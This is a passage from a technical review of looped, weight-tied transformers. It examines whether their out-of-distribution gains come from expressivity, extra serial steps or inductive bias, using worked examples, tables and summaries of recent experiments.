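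A looped model must use the same a four times. With a = ½, its training loss is 0.0039 per coefficient at both scales, and its loss at 2.5 is 0.000015. It doesn't fit the training data perfectly, but it has no idle layers whose weights could cause errors at other scales.

Gatmiry and colleagues proved general versions of both observations. If the largest scale is at least ten times the smallest, there is a training distribution for which some untied L-layer model has the lowest possible loss, yet its loss on shifted data grows at least ninefold with each added layer. They proved only that such a model exists, so training may well find a better one. For looped models, they proved a result about every loss-minimising solution with weights in a suitable range. If the training data include enough large scales in every direction, these solutions have a small error on any test distribution whose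 scales lie within a slightly narrower range than the training scales. The untied class contains every looped model, so the contrast is one of inductive bias.

The experiments used restricted linear models trained on two, five or nine scales between 1 and 8 and tested up to 0.5 away from those scales. The looped models were more robust in all three cases, especially with two training scales. This fits the idea of idle layers, since more training scales leave fewer weights unconstrained.

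Tying also reduces expressivity. Let R be the ratio of the largest scale to the smallest. The number of untied layers needed in the restricted model grows like √R, because different layers can take steps of different sizes. The known construction for looped models uses plain gradient descent, and its number of loops grows like R. At R = 100, it needs about ten times as many loops as the untied model needs layers, ignoring constants. With unrestricted attention, a looped model with eight extra layers can use Newton's method, and the number of loops grows only like log R. No fixed depth is enough for every scale, whether or not the layers are tied. For any L-layer model of this type and any problem, some rescaling of the inputs by at most 2ᴸ makes the answer wrong by at least a quarter.

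These results concern solutions that minimise the loss, which training might not reach. In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) proved that the best looped linear transformer for a single input distribution performs preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed matrix. For inputs with equal variance in all directions and long enough prompts, they also proved that gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, comes close to this solution. Their OOD guarantee holds for test covariances from just above zero to just below twice the training covariance. The upper limit is the same as Xue and colleagues', since γ₁ + γ₂ is twice the training scale when the two scales are equal.

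An earlier experiment on ordinary transformers with softmax fits this limit. In *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer looped transformer and a standard 12-layer one on in-context regression. The two did about equally well in distribution, although the looped model had a twelfth of the parameters. The looped model did better than the standard one when inputs varied more in some directions than in others, but worse when the researchers tripled all inputs. This multiplies the inputs' variance by nine, far beyond the factor of two in the linear theory. The theory does not cover softmax attention, so the match is only suggestive, but it gives reason to doubt that robustness to one kind of shift implies robustness in general. Yang, Lee and colleagues conclude that their looped model imitates an iterative algorithm on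 its training distribution and has not found one that works on every input.

Their results also show that tying weights can reduce performance. A looped model trained with 12 iterations did not match the 12-layer model, and a single looped layer needed about 20 iterations to match eight untied layers. In real networks, adding loops can therefore still improve the ID fit, so a comparison between loop counts needs the same ID check as any other comparison.

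### A rule and a lookup table

In the cycle and regression examples, the OOD gain comes from the function class alone. More often, shortcuts stay in the class no matter how many steps the model takes, and the learner has to favour other functions. Xue and colleagues' Theorem 3.5 covers this case. It assumes that every function in the class is a sum g + h, where g comes from a structured part and h from a shortcut part. The learner minimises the ID loss plus a penalty on each part.

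The theorem needs several assumptions:

- A structured function has similar losses ID and OOD, within a constant factor.
- The learned shortcut can't repair the structured part's errors on OOD data.
- A shortcut with a small penalty has small outputs.
- The best structured fit has a bounded penalty, ρₖ.

Let εₖ be the lowest ID loss that the structured part can reach alone, and δₖ the lowest penalised ID loss that the shortcut part can reach alone. Then

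- ID loss ≤ δₖ
- C₁εₖ ≤ OOD loss ≤ C₂(εₖ + ρₖ)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that come from the assumptions. The learner could always use the best shortcut and nothing else, so its ID loss can't be above δₖ. The lower OOD bound holds because the shortcut can't make up for what the structured part gets wrong. For the upper bound, compare the learned function with the best structured fit on its own. The learned one has a penalised loss no higher than εₖ + ρₖ, so its shortcut must have a small penalty and therefore small outputs. If δₖ is tiny from the start and εₖ falls slowly as k grows, OOD performance will keep improving long after ID performance has levelled off.

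Each input in their numerical example consists of eight signs, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is twice the second sign. The first sign is always +1 in training and always −1 in the test. The structured part multiplies each sign by its own weight k times and adds up the results. Each weight is between 0 and 1.1, so after k steps a sign's total weight is at most 1.1ᵏ. The shortcut part is a lookup table with one entry for each of the 256 possible inputs, and repetition does not change it. The penalty is 0.00001 times the sum of all squared weights and table entries.

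At k = 1 the structured part can give the second sign a weight of 1.1 at most, and the target is 2. The table supplies nearly all of the missing 0.9 on the training inputs, so the ID loss is only about 0.0000013. On the test inputs the table is empty, because filling in those entries would add to the penalty without reducing the training loss. The OOD loss is therefore 0.9², or 0.81. Solving the example for larger k gives:

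| k | Largest structured weight, 1.1ᵏ | OOD loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 0.0026 |
| 8 | 2.14 | less than 0.000001 |

The general theorem guarantees only that the loss at k = 8 is at most 0.056, which is a very loose bound. Its lower bound at k = 1 is exact.

Both expressivity and inductive bias are necessary to explain this mechanism. The structured part becomes more expressive as k increases, and it can't represent the rule until 1.1ᵏ reaches 2. Expressivity would not be enough without the penalty, because at k = 8 an unpenalised learner could still fit the training data with the table alone and fail the test completely.

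The example also shows a weakness in the coverage test, which checks only whether the class contains the right function. Since the table can hold any 256 answers, the full class contains every function on these inputs at every k, including one that is right both ID and OOD. Its expressivity therefore doesn't change with k, but the penalty does. The lowest penalty for a completely correct function falls from about 0.0021 at k = 1, where it needs all 256 table entries, to about 0.000012 at k = 8, where it needs none. An investigator who used only this test would rule out expressivity and miss the effect of the extra steps. It is more useful to check whether the class contains the right function with a penalty low enough for the learner to select it.

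Whether extra steps help or hurt depends on the per-step limit, here 1.1. If the limit were 0.9 and the target weight 0.8, one step could represent the rule exactly, but eight steps could reach a weight of only 0.43, and the OOD loss would be at least 0.14. Extra steps help in Xue and colleagues' example because they chose a structured part that grows with repetition and a target that needs that growth.

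### How much of the restriction a real network keeps

In the cycle example, the model's whole state between steps is one of three numbers. A transformer's hidden state can hold far more information, and this extra capacity can remove the restriction. For example, the state could be a pair (x, c), where c is a counter that starts at 0. For the first three steps the function leaves x unchanged and adds 1 to c, and at the fourth it replaces x with g(x). The same function runs all four times and needs only twelve states, yet g can be any of the 27 functions, including the two wrong ones that fit the training data.

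Saunshi and colleagues use the same idea to show that a looped transformer can simulate a non-looped one. One extra coordinate of the hidden state counts the passes. The shared block contains the attention heads of all the different layers, and the counter activates only those of the current layer. The other heads attend to a dummy token and return zero. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) proves that a weight-tied transformer can exactly reproduce any untied one if it is wide enough. The width needed in this construction grows linearly with the number of layers if each layer has one attention head, but exponentially if each has several.

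Weight tying is therefore a strict restriction only at a fixed width. A wide looped network may still be able to represent all the shortcuts, though training would have to find a counter and a way to switch behaviour between passes. The restriction in the small example then becomes at most a preference, and its strength has to be measured by experiment. Xue and colleagues' looped transformers kept improving OOD with more loops even when they received the loop number as an input, so strict repetition can't fully explain their gains.

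A trained network can end up repeating a step even when nothing forces it to. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave transformers the edges of a random 16-node cycle in shuffled order and asked which node lies H steps from a given start. Each prompt used a new cycle, so the model had to follow the edges and couldn't memorise one permutation. They compared a looped model, which applied four layers eight times and received the loop number, with an untied model that had 32 layers and eight times as many parameters.

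The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the intermediate nodes from the hidden state after each layer. For H = 4, successive nodes became readable a few layers apart in the looped model, and the answer was readable by layer 16. In an untied model that had also learned the task, no node beyond the start was readable for the first 25 layers, then all of them became readable between layers 26 and 30. Swapping in hidden states from a prompt with the same cycle but a different start confirmed that the looped model uses these intermediate nodes to get its answer.

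Tying seems to favour step-by-step solutions, even in a network with the capacity for others. How much it improves accuracy depends on the training settings. At a learning rate of 0.001, the looped model solved the task in all five runs and the untied model in none. At 0.0003, the looped model again solved it in all five and the untied model in four. Testing only the higher rate would have greatly overstated the advantage of looping. At that rate, adding training signals at layers 8, 16 and 24 let the untied model succeed in two of five runs, and it then advanced through the nodes in steps, much as the looped model did. Untied layers can therefore represent a step-by-step solution but are less likely to learn one without the extra signals.

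These results are in-distribution, since the test cycles are the same length as the training cycles. They support the claim that looping encourages iteration, but not that iteration will carry over to new kinds of input. With 32-node cycles, where going backwards is no longer a shortcut for step counts up to 15, the looped model mastered the first six step counts in one run, one in another and none in the third. The untied model mastered only the first step count in each run.

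If looping left only one solution, as in the cycle example at k = 4, repeated training runs should agree on OOD data. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* reports a wide spread between looped runs on binary addition, which means looping made a good solution reachable there without removing the bad ones.

Xue and colleagues call the lookup-table example stylised and do not claim that longer reasoning always helps. Some shortcuts may look natural enough to persist under repetition and avoid the penalty, in which case, they write, training with more steps may not improve OOD generalisation.

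## Separating the steps used in training from the steps used at test time

The number of steps a looped model runs in training influences which weights fit the data, and the number it runs at test time sets how much computation it does with those weights. Most comparisons raise both numbers together, so a better OOD score could come from either. To separate the two effects, researchers can train models with different numbers of steps, freeze the weights, and test each model at several step counts.

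The smallest version of this design has four cells:

| | Few steps at test time | Many steps at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Few steps in training | Baseline | Same weights, more computation |
| Many steps in training | Different weights, same computation as the baseline | Both changes together |

If OOD accuracy rises from left to right in the top row, the model had already learned a usable rule and only lacked the steps to run it, so serial computation explains the gain. The two models in the right-hand column run for the same number of steps and have the same hypothesis class, so any difference between them must come from which weights training selected. Expressivity may still have contributed indirectly, because a model trained with too few steps to compute the right rule has to fit the data some other way. The bottom left cell is the hardest to interpret, because a model that learned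 to finish in many steps may be cut off before it finishes.

The regression model of Xue and colleagues, with training scales 1 and 3, is simple enough that all four cells can be calculated exactly. Each step moves the estimate towards β/ω, where β is the correct coefficient and ω depends on the number of training steps.

| Steps in training | Steps at test time | Loss at the training scales | Loss at scale 2.5 |
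|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.0035 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.000015 |

Extra test steps make the two-step model worse. Its ω is 0.75, so further steps move the estimate towards 1.33β. The eight-step model's estimate settles within 0.4% of β. Extra test steps therefore help only the model trained with them. The ID loss also varies between cells, so a crossed experiment has to report ID performance in every cell.

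### Looped transformers on 4-hop induction

Xue and colleagues' experiments cover parts of this design. The first uses a task called 4-hop induction, with sequences of 12 symbols from an alphabet of four. The model must start at the last symbol, find the most recent earlier occurrence of the same symbol, move to the position just after it, and repeat from there. After four hops, it outputs the symbol it has reached. For example, in the shorter sequence c d a c b a, the first hop goes from the final a to the second c, which follows the earlier a. The second hop goes to d, which follows the first c.

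A sequence is ID if the positions visited add up to an even number and OOD if they add up to an odd one, so the OOD sequences are as long as the ID ones and need as many hops, unlike in tests of length generalisation. Xue and colleagues trained a single transformer block with between 1 and 48 loops, using eight seeds. Average ID accuracy was close to 100% at about 2 loops, while OOD accuracy kept rising until about 44. When the model also received the loop number as an input, OOD accuracy rose until about 36 loops.

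Each model seems to have run the same number of loops in the test as in training, so this experiment changes both numbers at once. Still, a shortage of serial steps can probably explain only the start of the rise, because roughly five passes should be enough for four hops, with one pass for every position to look up the symbol before it and one for each hop. The gains far beyond that point suggest that adding loops also changes which solution training selects. Xue and colleagues set weight decay, the usual explicit penalty on large weights, to zero, so any preference for better solutions had to come from some other part of training. Running the 8-loop model for 44 loops, and the 44-loop model for 8, would be an easy way to test this explanation.

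### Token budgets in reinforcement learning

The second experiment does at least partly control the number of steps at test time. It trains Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Only a correct final answer earns a reward. The researchers vary the token budget, the maximum length of a solution, up to 4,096 tokens.

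The ID task was to find the largest rational root n/m of a polynomial and report |n|·|m|. For example, the largest root of 144x³ − 276x² − 104x − 9 is 9/4, so the answer is 36. The OOD task was to evaluate expressions with mixed arithmetic operations. Xue and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of ten attempts was right. ID accuracy peaked at a training budget of 256 tokens and then fell slightly, while OOD accuracy rose steadily up to 4,096 tokens. The pattern was the same when they scored single attempts, though ID scores were somewhat noisier.

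In one evaluation, each model had the same budget at test time as in training. In the other, which corresponds to the right-hand column of the design, every model could write up to 4,096 tokens, and the OOD trend was the same. Here the models share an architecture and a test budget, so the difference between them lies in their weights.

Solution lengths suggest what the models learned in training. With budgets of 128 and 256, the average reward stayed near zero for a long time, then began to rise just as the solutions suddenly became shorter. These models ended up giving answers with little working. With a budget of 4,096, solutions grew longer throughout training. The tight budgets probably led to short solutions because a solution cut off before its answer earns no reward, so training rewards any method of answering quickly.

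One ID problem asks for the smallest root of 5x³ + 13x² + 4x − 4 = 0, which is −2, so the answer is 2. Models trained with all three budgets got it right:

- The 128-token model wrote only the answer.
- The 256-token model listed the roots as −4, −2 and 1/2 and then called −2 the smallest. Two of these roots are wrong, and the smallest number on the list is −4, so the answer does not follow from the working.
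- The 4,096-token model tested possible roots one by one, found −2, divided it out and solved the remaining quadratic. It wrongly rejected −1 along the way but recovered it from the quadratic.

A single problem proves little, but it fits the pattern in the lengths.

The control is weaker than it looks, because a budget limits how much a model may write but does not make it write more. A model that has learned to answer in 100 tokens will probably do so even when 4,096 are available, so the model trained with the 4,096-token budget probably still uses more serial steps on the OOD problems. The experiment supports the claim that the training budget changed the model's behaviour, but part of that change may be that it uses more computation. Preventing the short-budget model from answering early would help to separate the effect of steps used in training from the effect of steps used at test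 time.

Another possibility is that the original model could already do mixed arithmetic step by step and that training with a tight budget suppressed this ability. The OOD curve would then measure how much of the ability survives, which could be checked by comparing it with the model's OOD accuracy before fine-tuning. The evidence is also limited to three seeds, one model of 1.5 billion parameters, one pair of tasks and 100 validation problems for each task.

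### Running a trained model for longer

A separate line of research keeps training fixed and adds steps only at test time. It began with recurrent networks for images and bit strings, which can repeat a block of layers more times on harder problems. In early work, networks trained on 9×9 mazes could solve 13×13 ones, but they performed worse when they ran for much longer than in training. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, named this problem overthinking and made two changes to prevent it.

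The first change, recall, feeds the original problem back into the network at every iteration so that the network can't lose it. The second is a training method that runs the network for a random number of iterations, then trains it to reach the solution from the result in a further random number of iterations. This discourages behaviour tied to a particular iteration, such as an operation that happens only on the fifth. With both changes, networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 59×59 and 201×201 mazes with high success rates. Other networks, trained with at most 30 iterations to compute running parity on 32-bit strings, could also compute it on 512-bit strings.

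*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) proposes path independence as a general explanation for why some networks benefit from extra iterations. A network is path-independent if its long-run behaviour on a given input is the same wherever it starts. For example, repeatedly replacing x with (x + 1)/2 is path-independent because x approaches 1 from any starting value, but repeatedly adding 1 is not, because the result depends on both the starting value and the number of steps.

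To measure path independence, the researchers ran a network on an input, ran it again on the same input starting from the final state it had reached on a different one, and compared the two final states. A score of 1 means the two states point in the same direction. On 13×13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze and one with a score of 0.32 solved 87%. When they searched for starting states that would mislead the networks, accuracy stayed at 100% for the first network and fell to zero for the second.

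They then retrained 12 networks on running parity. Randomising the starting state or the number of iterations during training raised both path independence and accuracy, while penalising path independence lowered both. None of these changes alters the hypothesis class, so this is good evidence that inductive bias determines whether extra steps are useful. But the same work also contains a clear case of missing computation. Some five-layer networks already had the right rule in their weights but did poorly even on in-distribution data at their training depth, then reached perfect accuracy when they ran for many more iterations.

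A path-independent model can settle into a state that gives the wrong answer. At scale 2.5, the two-step regression model reaches 1.33β from any starting estimate, so it is path-independent there, but it still gets worse with extra steps.

### A finite window for extra loops

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, calculated when overthinking begins in a simplified transformer. The task was graph connectivity, and they varied the number of training loops K and the number of test loops T separately. After t loops, the state of their model is

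E + γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2) · (P^(3ᵗ) − E)

Here P describes the edges of the graph, and all entries of the matrix E are equal, so it treats all pairs of nodes alike. Each loop triples the distance covered, as each layer did in the connectivity model of Ye and colleagues. The learned weights affect the result only through γ.

If γ is exactly 1, extra loops are harmless. But when K loops are too few to finish spreading information through the training graphs, training settles on a γ slightly below 1. This reduces the training loss by shrinking the unfinished part of the computation, but it also shrinks the useful part, and every extra loop shrinks both further. For example, if the factor in front of the bracket is 0.99 after the three loops used in training, it is 0.75 after six, 0.08 after eight and 0.0005 after nine. By then almost nothing but E is left, and the model predicts paths where none exist.

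The result is a range of useful values of T. In one experiment, a block was trained with three loops on four-node paths and tested on a graph of two 16-node paths. With six loops, it labelled every pair of nodes correctly, but it made mistakes with too few loops or too many. The lower end of the range depends on how far information has to travel in the test graph, and therefore on how much serial computation is needed. The upper end also depends on γ, and therefore on training. On random graphs, training with more loops widened the range.

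More training loops can also make the right weights harder to find. With K = 8, the loss depends on γ raised to the power 3,280. Since γ starts at about 0.96, this power is practically zero, and so is the training signal. Under a small compute budget, Yang, Huang and colleagues reached the hardest graphs with K = 4. With ten times as much compute, the models trained with K = 4 and K = 6 solved every test graph, while the model trained with K = 8 still made no progress. Starting closer to γ = 1 removed the problem, but it also made the untrained model better. The theory assumes attention without softmax and symmetric initial weights, so these loop counts won't carry over to ordinary transformers.

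### What recall and normalisation contribute

*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* uses fixed points, the states that another loop leaves unchanged, to explain why recall matters so much. A model can run indefinitely without overthinking if it settles into a fixed point that gives the right answer. Without recall, the input affects only the starting state. For instance, if each step halves the state, the state converges to 0 for every input. If each step also adds the input x₀, the state converges to 2x₀.

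For almost all settings of its weights, a model without recall has only isolated fixed points, and the input can only determine which one the model reaches. Such a model could in principle carry an exact copy of the input in its state, but almost any small change to the weights would make the copy fade or grow. Recall therefore adds robustness to a solution that the model could otherwise represent only with perfectly tuned weights.

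The other ingredient is outer normalisation, which rescales the state at the end of each loop. A fixed point is stable if small disturbances shrink from loop to loop, which happens when a number called the spectral radius is below 1. In one sudoku model the spectral radius was 0.96, but it was 5.59 when calculated at the same states without the normalisation step.

The experiments trained one-layer looped transformers with at most 30 loops and tested them with 500. Each figure below is the percentage of harder problems solved, averaged over ten seeds, for the best combination of learning rate and design.

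| Task | Recall and outer normalisation | Recall only | No recall | 15 untied layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 34.7 | 21.3 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| Chess puzzles | 41.3 | 36.8 | 17.2 | 40.5 |
| Running parity, 32 to 512 bits | 99.9 | 95.6 | 0.0 | not tested |

Only some of these gaps meet the requirement of equal ID accuracy. The parity result comes close, because one model without recall reached 95% on 32-bit strings but solved no 512-bit strings. In sudoku, the models already differed widely on easy puzzles, where the untied network never got above 4%. In chess, the best looped and untied models were nearly equal on both easy puzzles (78.3% and 78.0%) and hard ones, so looping gave no clear OOD advantage. Results also depended heavily on the learning rate. The best parity design's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 28.9% when the rate was ten times higher.

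Normalisation can also change how much each extra loop reduces the error. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) studies a model that has to find a matrix's dominant direction. The power method does this by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. Each step scales the error by λ₂/λ₁, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the largest and second-largest eigenvalues. Without layer normalisation, each loop of the trained model scales its error on new data by (1 + γλ₂)/(1 + γλ₁), where γ is a constant fixed by training, and further training cannot improve this rate. With λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.5 and γ = 1, the factor is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the power method, so ten loops leave about 6% of the error instead of 0.1%.

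### Choosing when to stop

Even a model with a good rule needs a way to set how many loops it runs. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* compares four ways of setting this number when training on binary addition. The models trained on numbers with fewer than 20 digits, using at most 20 loops, and were tested on numbers with 20 to 60 digits. One schedule always used 20 loops, and another used n loops for n digits. A third added a random offset of up to five to n. The fourth learned a probability of stopping after each loop, using reinforcement learning to favour stopping points with low loss.

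The table gives OOD accuracy in per cent, averaged over up to 32 runs. The last column gives the standard deviation of the second column's scores across runs.

| Loops in training | Best loop chosen afterwards | Loop chosen in advance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 7.4 |
| n | 22.1 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| n plus a random offset | 30.9 | 29.6 | 5.9 |
| Learned random stopping | 45.0 | 39.2 | 2.7 |

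In the second column, a problem counts as solved if the answer is right after any number of loops up to n + 2. Nobody could use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the answer. It also rewards instability, since a model whose output keeps changing, with an independent 5% chance of being right at each loop, would score 64% over 20 loops. The third column uses a stopping rule that does not depend on the answer. Always using 20 loops looks better than the random offset in the second column, but is much worse in the third.

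Part of the difference between the columns may be legitimate, because a model limited to 20 loops might need more for 60 digits. The second column therefore helps show whether a right answer appears at any depth. A comparison between architectures should use the third column, especially if one of them has no loops to choose from.

All four schedules train the same architecture, so the differences between them come from training. Random stopping probably helps because the model has to be right at several neighbouring depths. In a test of this explanation, averaging the loss over the same range of depths without any randomness reduced the standard deviation to 3.9 points, but it also reduced mean accuracy from 30.9% to 27.6%. The large spread under the two fixed schedules persisted when all runs started from the same weights, and also when they saw the examples in the same order, so either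 source of randomness is enough to produce it.

Allowing more training loops did not always improve OOD accuracy here. With learned stopping and the best loop chosen afterwards, accuracy was 26.3% when training was capped at 5 loops, 48.7% at 10, 45.8% at 15 and 45.0% at 20. The steady gains that Xue and colleagues found on 4-hop induction may therefore depend on the task or the training method.

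Learned stopping also raised accuracy on recognising balanced brackets and on listing the distinct symbols in a sequence. On copying, results varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, but the models solved only 41.3% of the longer inputs with a loop chosen in advance, compared with 54.4% for models trained with the random offset.

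## Holding depth fixed and varying how many layers share weights

A looped model uses the same weights at every step, and it also takes a different number of steps from an ordinary model. To isolate the effect of weight tying, researchers compare a looped model with an untied model of the same width and effective depth, so that only the number of distinct layers differs.

Varying how many layers share weights at a fixed depth is the cleanest test of inductive bias available, because the untied class contains every function in the tied class. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) reports that an untied language model with identical copies of the block reproduces the looped model's outputs and loss exactly. So if a tied and an untied model perform equally well in distribution and the tied one does better out of distribution, expressivity can't explain the gain.

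The argument does not apply when tying makes a model worse, because the tied class may lack the functions it needs or training may have failed to find them. The argument also requires that the looped model have no parts that the untied one lacks. The looped models of Sesodia and colleagues add a learned vector at the start of each loop and the untied ones do not, so copying the layers does not quite reproduce the looped model. Both models must also run the same number of layers, because extra loops at test time give the looped model more serial steps.

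### What each control leaves unmatched

Many comparisons match something else, and then an OOD advantage for the tied model has more than one possible cause.

| Held equal | What still differs | Possible causes of a gain from tying |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and width | The tied model is deeper | Serial steps or inductive bias |
| Parameters and depth | The tied model is wider | Width or inductive bias |
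| Compute only | Depth and width can both differ | Any of these |
| Width and depth | The untied model has more parameters | Inductive bias, including easier training |

The second row is the easiest to misread because a layer's parameter count grows with the square of its width. Twelve untied layers with the same total parameter count as one shared layer can therefore be only 29% as wide (1/√12). *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) surveys looped language models and concludes that the benefits of sharing weights at a fixed parameter count do not necessarily hold at a fixed depth.

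The choice of control can reverse the result. In *Truncate or Not?*, a model that looped its block twice had a slightly higher loss (by 0.013 on average) than an untied model of the same width. When the researchers widened the looped model to about 80% of the untied model's parameters, it had the lower loss in all twelve pairs of runs, but it used 15–22% more compute.

Even at equal width and depth, tying weights changes training. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, y = w₂w₁x, and both weights equal w. If the weights are untied, the derivative of y with respect to each is wx. If they are tied, y = w²x and the derivative is 2wx. Plain gradient descent then moves the shared weight twice as far, and both multiplications use the change. *DeepLoop* (2026) points out that with R loops the update can be up to R times larger if the contributions from different loops point the same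 way. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each gradient by its recent size, cancel much of this factor, but the best learning rate may still differ between tied and untied models.

In the cycle-following experiment by Sesodia and colleagues, at a learning rate of 0.001 and an effective depth of 32, looped models with blocks of two, four or eight layers solved the task in at least four of five runs. A 16-layer block looped twice and a model with 32 untied layers never solved it. No model with an effective depth of eight or less solved it either, so depth was necessary but not sufficient. However, this ranking is specific to that learning rate. The untied model succeeded at 0.0003, as described earlier, and at 0.0001 the looped model with a four-layer block and the untied model each succeeded only once in five runs.

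The looped model learned over a wider range of learning rates than the untied model, including higher ones. If it differed only in having larger effective updates, it should have needed a lower rate. But the wider range may not come from tying alone, because only the looped models started with the output weights of each attention and feed-forward sublayer at zero, which tends to stabilise training.

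### Facts stored in layers that come too early

Kohli and colleagues give the clearest example of weight sharing across layers improving results at equal width and depth. Their artificial world had 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts. The training data contained all the facts individually, plus 273,600 questions that each chained two facts from a 95% subset. The other 5% were never combined in training. The ID test used new combinations of facts from the 95%, while the OOD test chained two facts from the 5%.

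The eight-layer untied model learned to answer new ID questions but stayed at zero on the OOD ones. Suppose the 5% includes "the performer of Imagine is John Lennon" and "the spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono". Recalling either fact takes one lookup, so an untied model can store it in any layer. But to name the spouse of the performer of Imagine, the model must look up Lennon first and then his spouse, so a later layer must hold the second fact. Many training questions use facts from the 95% as the second step, so training favours storing a copy of those facts in the later layers. No training question uses a fact from the 5% this way. If the later layers have no copy of the spouse fact, the model can find Lennon but not Ono. A looped model runs the same layers again, so one stored copy can serve both steps.

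The researchers checked this by applying the model's output layer to its intermediate states, to see which entity it would output at each depth. In the untied model, the intermediate entity appeared around layer 5 on ID questions but only from layer 7 on OOD questions, and the final answer never appeared. Then they corrupted the first half of a question and restored the correct state at one layer at a time. In the looped model, restoring any layer of the first loop helped recover the answer, which suggests that the second loop uses the result of the first.

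An untied model could solve the problem by storing every fact both early and late, but nothing in the training data rewards storing the second copy for the 5%. This explanation is much more specific than a general preference for simple solutions. It also suggests that tying should help when different steps need the same knowledge or the same operation, but gives no reason to expect a gain if each step needs its own.

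The looped model first memorised the training questions, then learned to answer new ID questions, and combined the unfamiliar facts only after its ID accuracy was nearly perfect. It took about 2,000 passes through the training data to converge with four loops and about 7,000 with two. Checkpoints from before and after the last stage share a hypothesis class and have similar ID accuracy, but their OOD accuracy differs greatly. Tying the weights therefore still left solutions that fit the training data but failed the OOD test.

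### Chains longer than those in training

Kohli and colleagues also tested longer chains of facts, using a smaller world of 200 entities and 10 relations. Training began with chains of two facts and added longer chains whenever the model reached 95% accuracy on new questions of the current length. Untied models with 8, 16 or 24 layers did not generalise beyond the lengths they had learned. Looped models trained with more than four loops did, but mostly when they ran for more loops than in training.

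This part of the study does not isolate the effect of tying weights. The looped models had learned longer chains than untied models of the same effective depth, so the two did not match in distribution. The looped models also took extra serial steps at test time, which the untied models could not do, so a lack of steps may explain much of the difference.

A comparison among the looped models is more informative about bias. All of them trained on chains of up to 12 facts. Models trained with six loops reached 14 facts and those trained with eight reached 19, although both could run for any number of loops in the test. Models trained with a random number of loops, up to eight, also reached 19. The results also depended on the starting weights. When each block's output matrices started with standard random weights instead of zeros, five runs of a five-loop model behaved very differently from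 one another, and one gained nothing from extra loops.

On an earlier version of the dataset, models trained on chains of up to 40 facts had done well on chains of 80. Swapping hidden states between questions showed that the models relied on the last few relations and ignored most of the chain. Different starting entities often led to the same final entity, so the last few relations could nearly determine the answer. The researchers then made every relation a permutation of the entities, so that following the same relations from different entities always led to different answers. After this change, the models no longer did well on chains of 80.

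### An algorithm whose speed depends on the training budget

*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm* examines which algorithm a looped model learns on group word problems. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The model reads a sequence of these operations and, after each one, reports the combined effect of all operations so far. The groups include S₄, the 24 permutations of four objects; S₅, the 120 permutations of five objects; and A₅, the half of S₅ that can be produced by an even number of swaps.

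The main measurement is the convergence time τ(n, i), the first loop after which the answer at position i of an n-element input no longer changes. If τ stays the same as inputs get longer, the model is using a shortcut. If it grows like log n, the model is probably combining neighbouring operations in pairs, as in the construction by Merrill and Sabharwal. If it grows in proportion to n, the model is processing the sequence serially. On a version of parity that revealed one bit per loop and so forced serial work, the measured τ grew by exactly one loop per bit.

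More common tests do not detect this difference. Among 64 models with perfect in-distribution accuracy, length generalisation ranged from 0 to 1, and from 0.10 to 0.95 across seeds of one training recipe. Skipping one loop changed none of the correct answers in any of the 50 models with enough correct answers to test. Skipping a loop has no effect once a model has settled on its answer, however it reached that answer.

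Every model that learned S₄ or A₅ worked serially, solving a steady number of new positions per loop. That number followed the training budget. For S₄, the results were:

| Loops in training for n elements | Minimum speed needed (positions per loop) | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

Across 23 models, speed grew as the minimum speed needed to the power 0.98. However, parity models never went slower than about one position per loop, and A₅ models reached only about 2.5 when they needed four. The accuracy of a model trained on S₅ with one loop per element shows serial progress through the input. On 32-element inputs, it was 0.13 after four loops, 0.26 after eight, 0.51 after 16 and 0.99 after 32. Corrupting the state at one position damaged only later positions that the model had not yet solved, so this serial progress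 does produce the answers.

The training-loop budget changes training but not the block's architecture, so models trained on slower schedules could in principle have learned a faster algorithm. This is good evidence that the number of training loops influences which solution a model learns, although the researchers did not search for a faster solution that was equally easy to train.

### Twelve layers with different degrees of sharing

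To isolate the effect of weight sharing, the researchers fixed the effective depth at 12 and varied the number of distinct layers, G, which the model used in rotation. With G = 3, for example, layers 1, 4, 7 and 10 shared weights. One series kept the width constant, so the parameter count grew about tenfold from G = 1 to G = 12. The other kept the parameter count constant by narrowing the model as G increased. The table gives per-position accuracy on 64-element inputs, twice the longest training length, averaged over three seeds.

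| Group and control | G = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 (untied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₄, equal width | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| S₄, equal parameters | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| A₅, equal width | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
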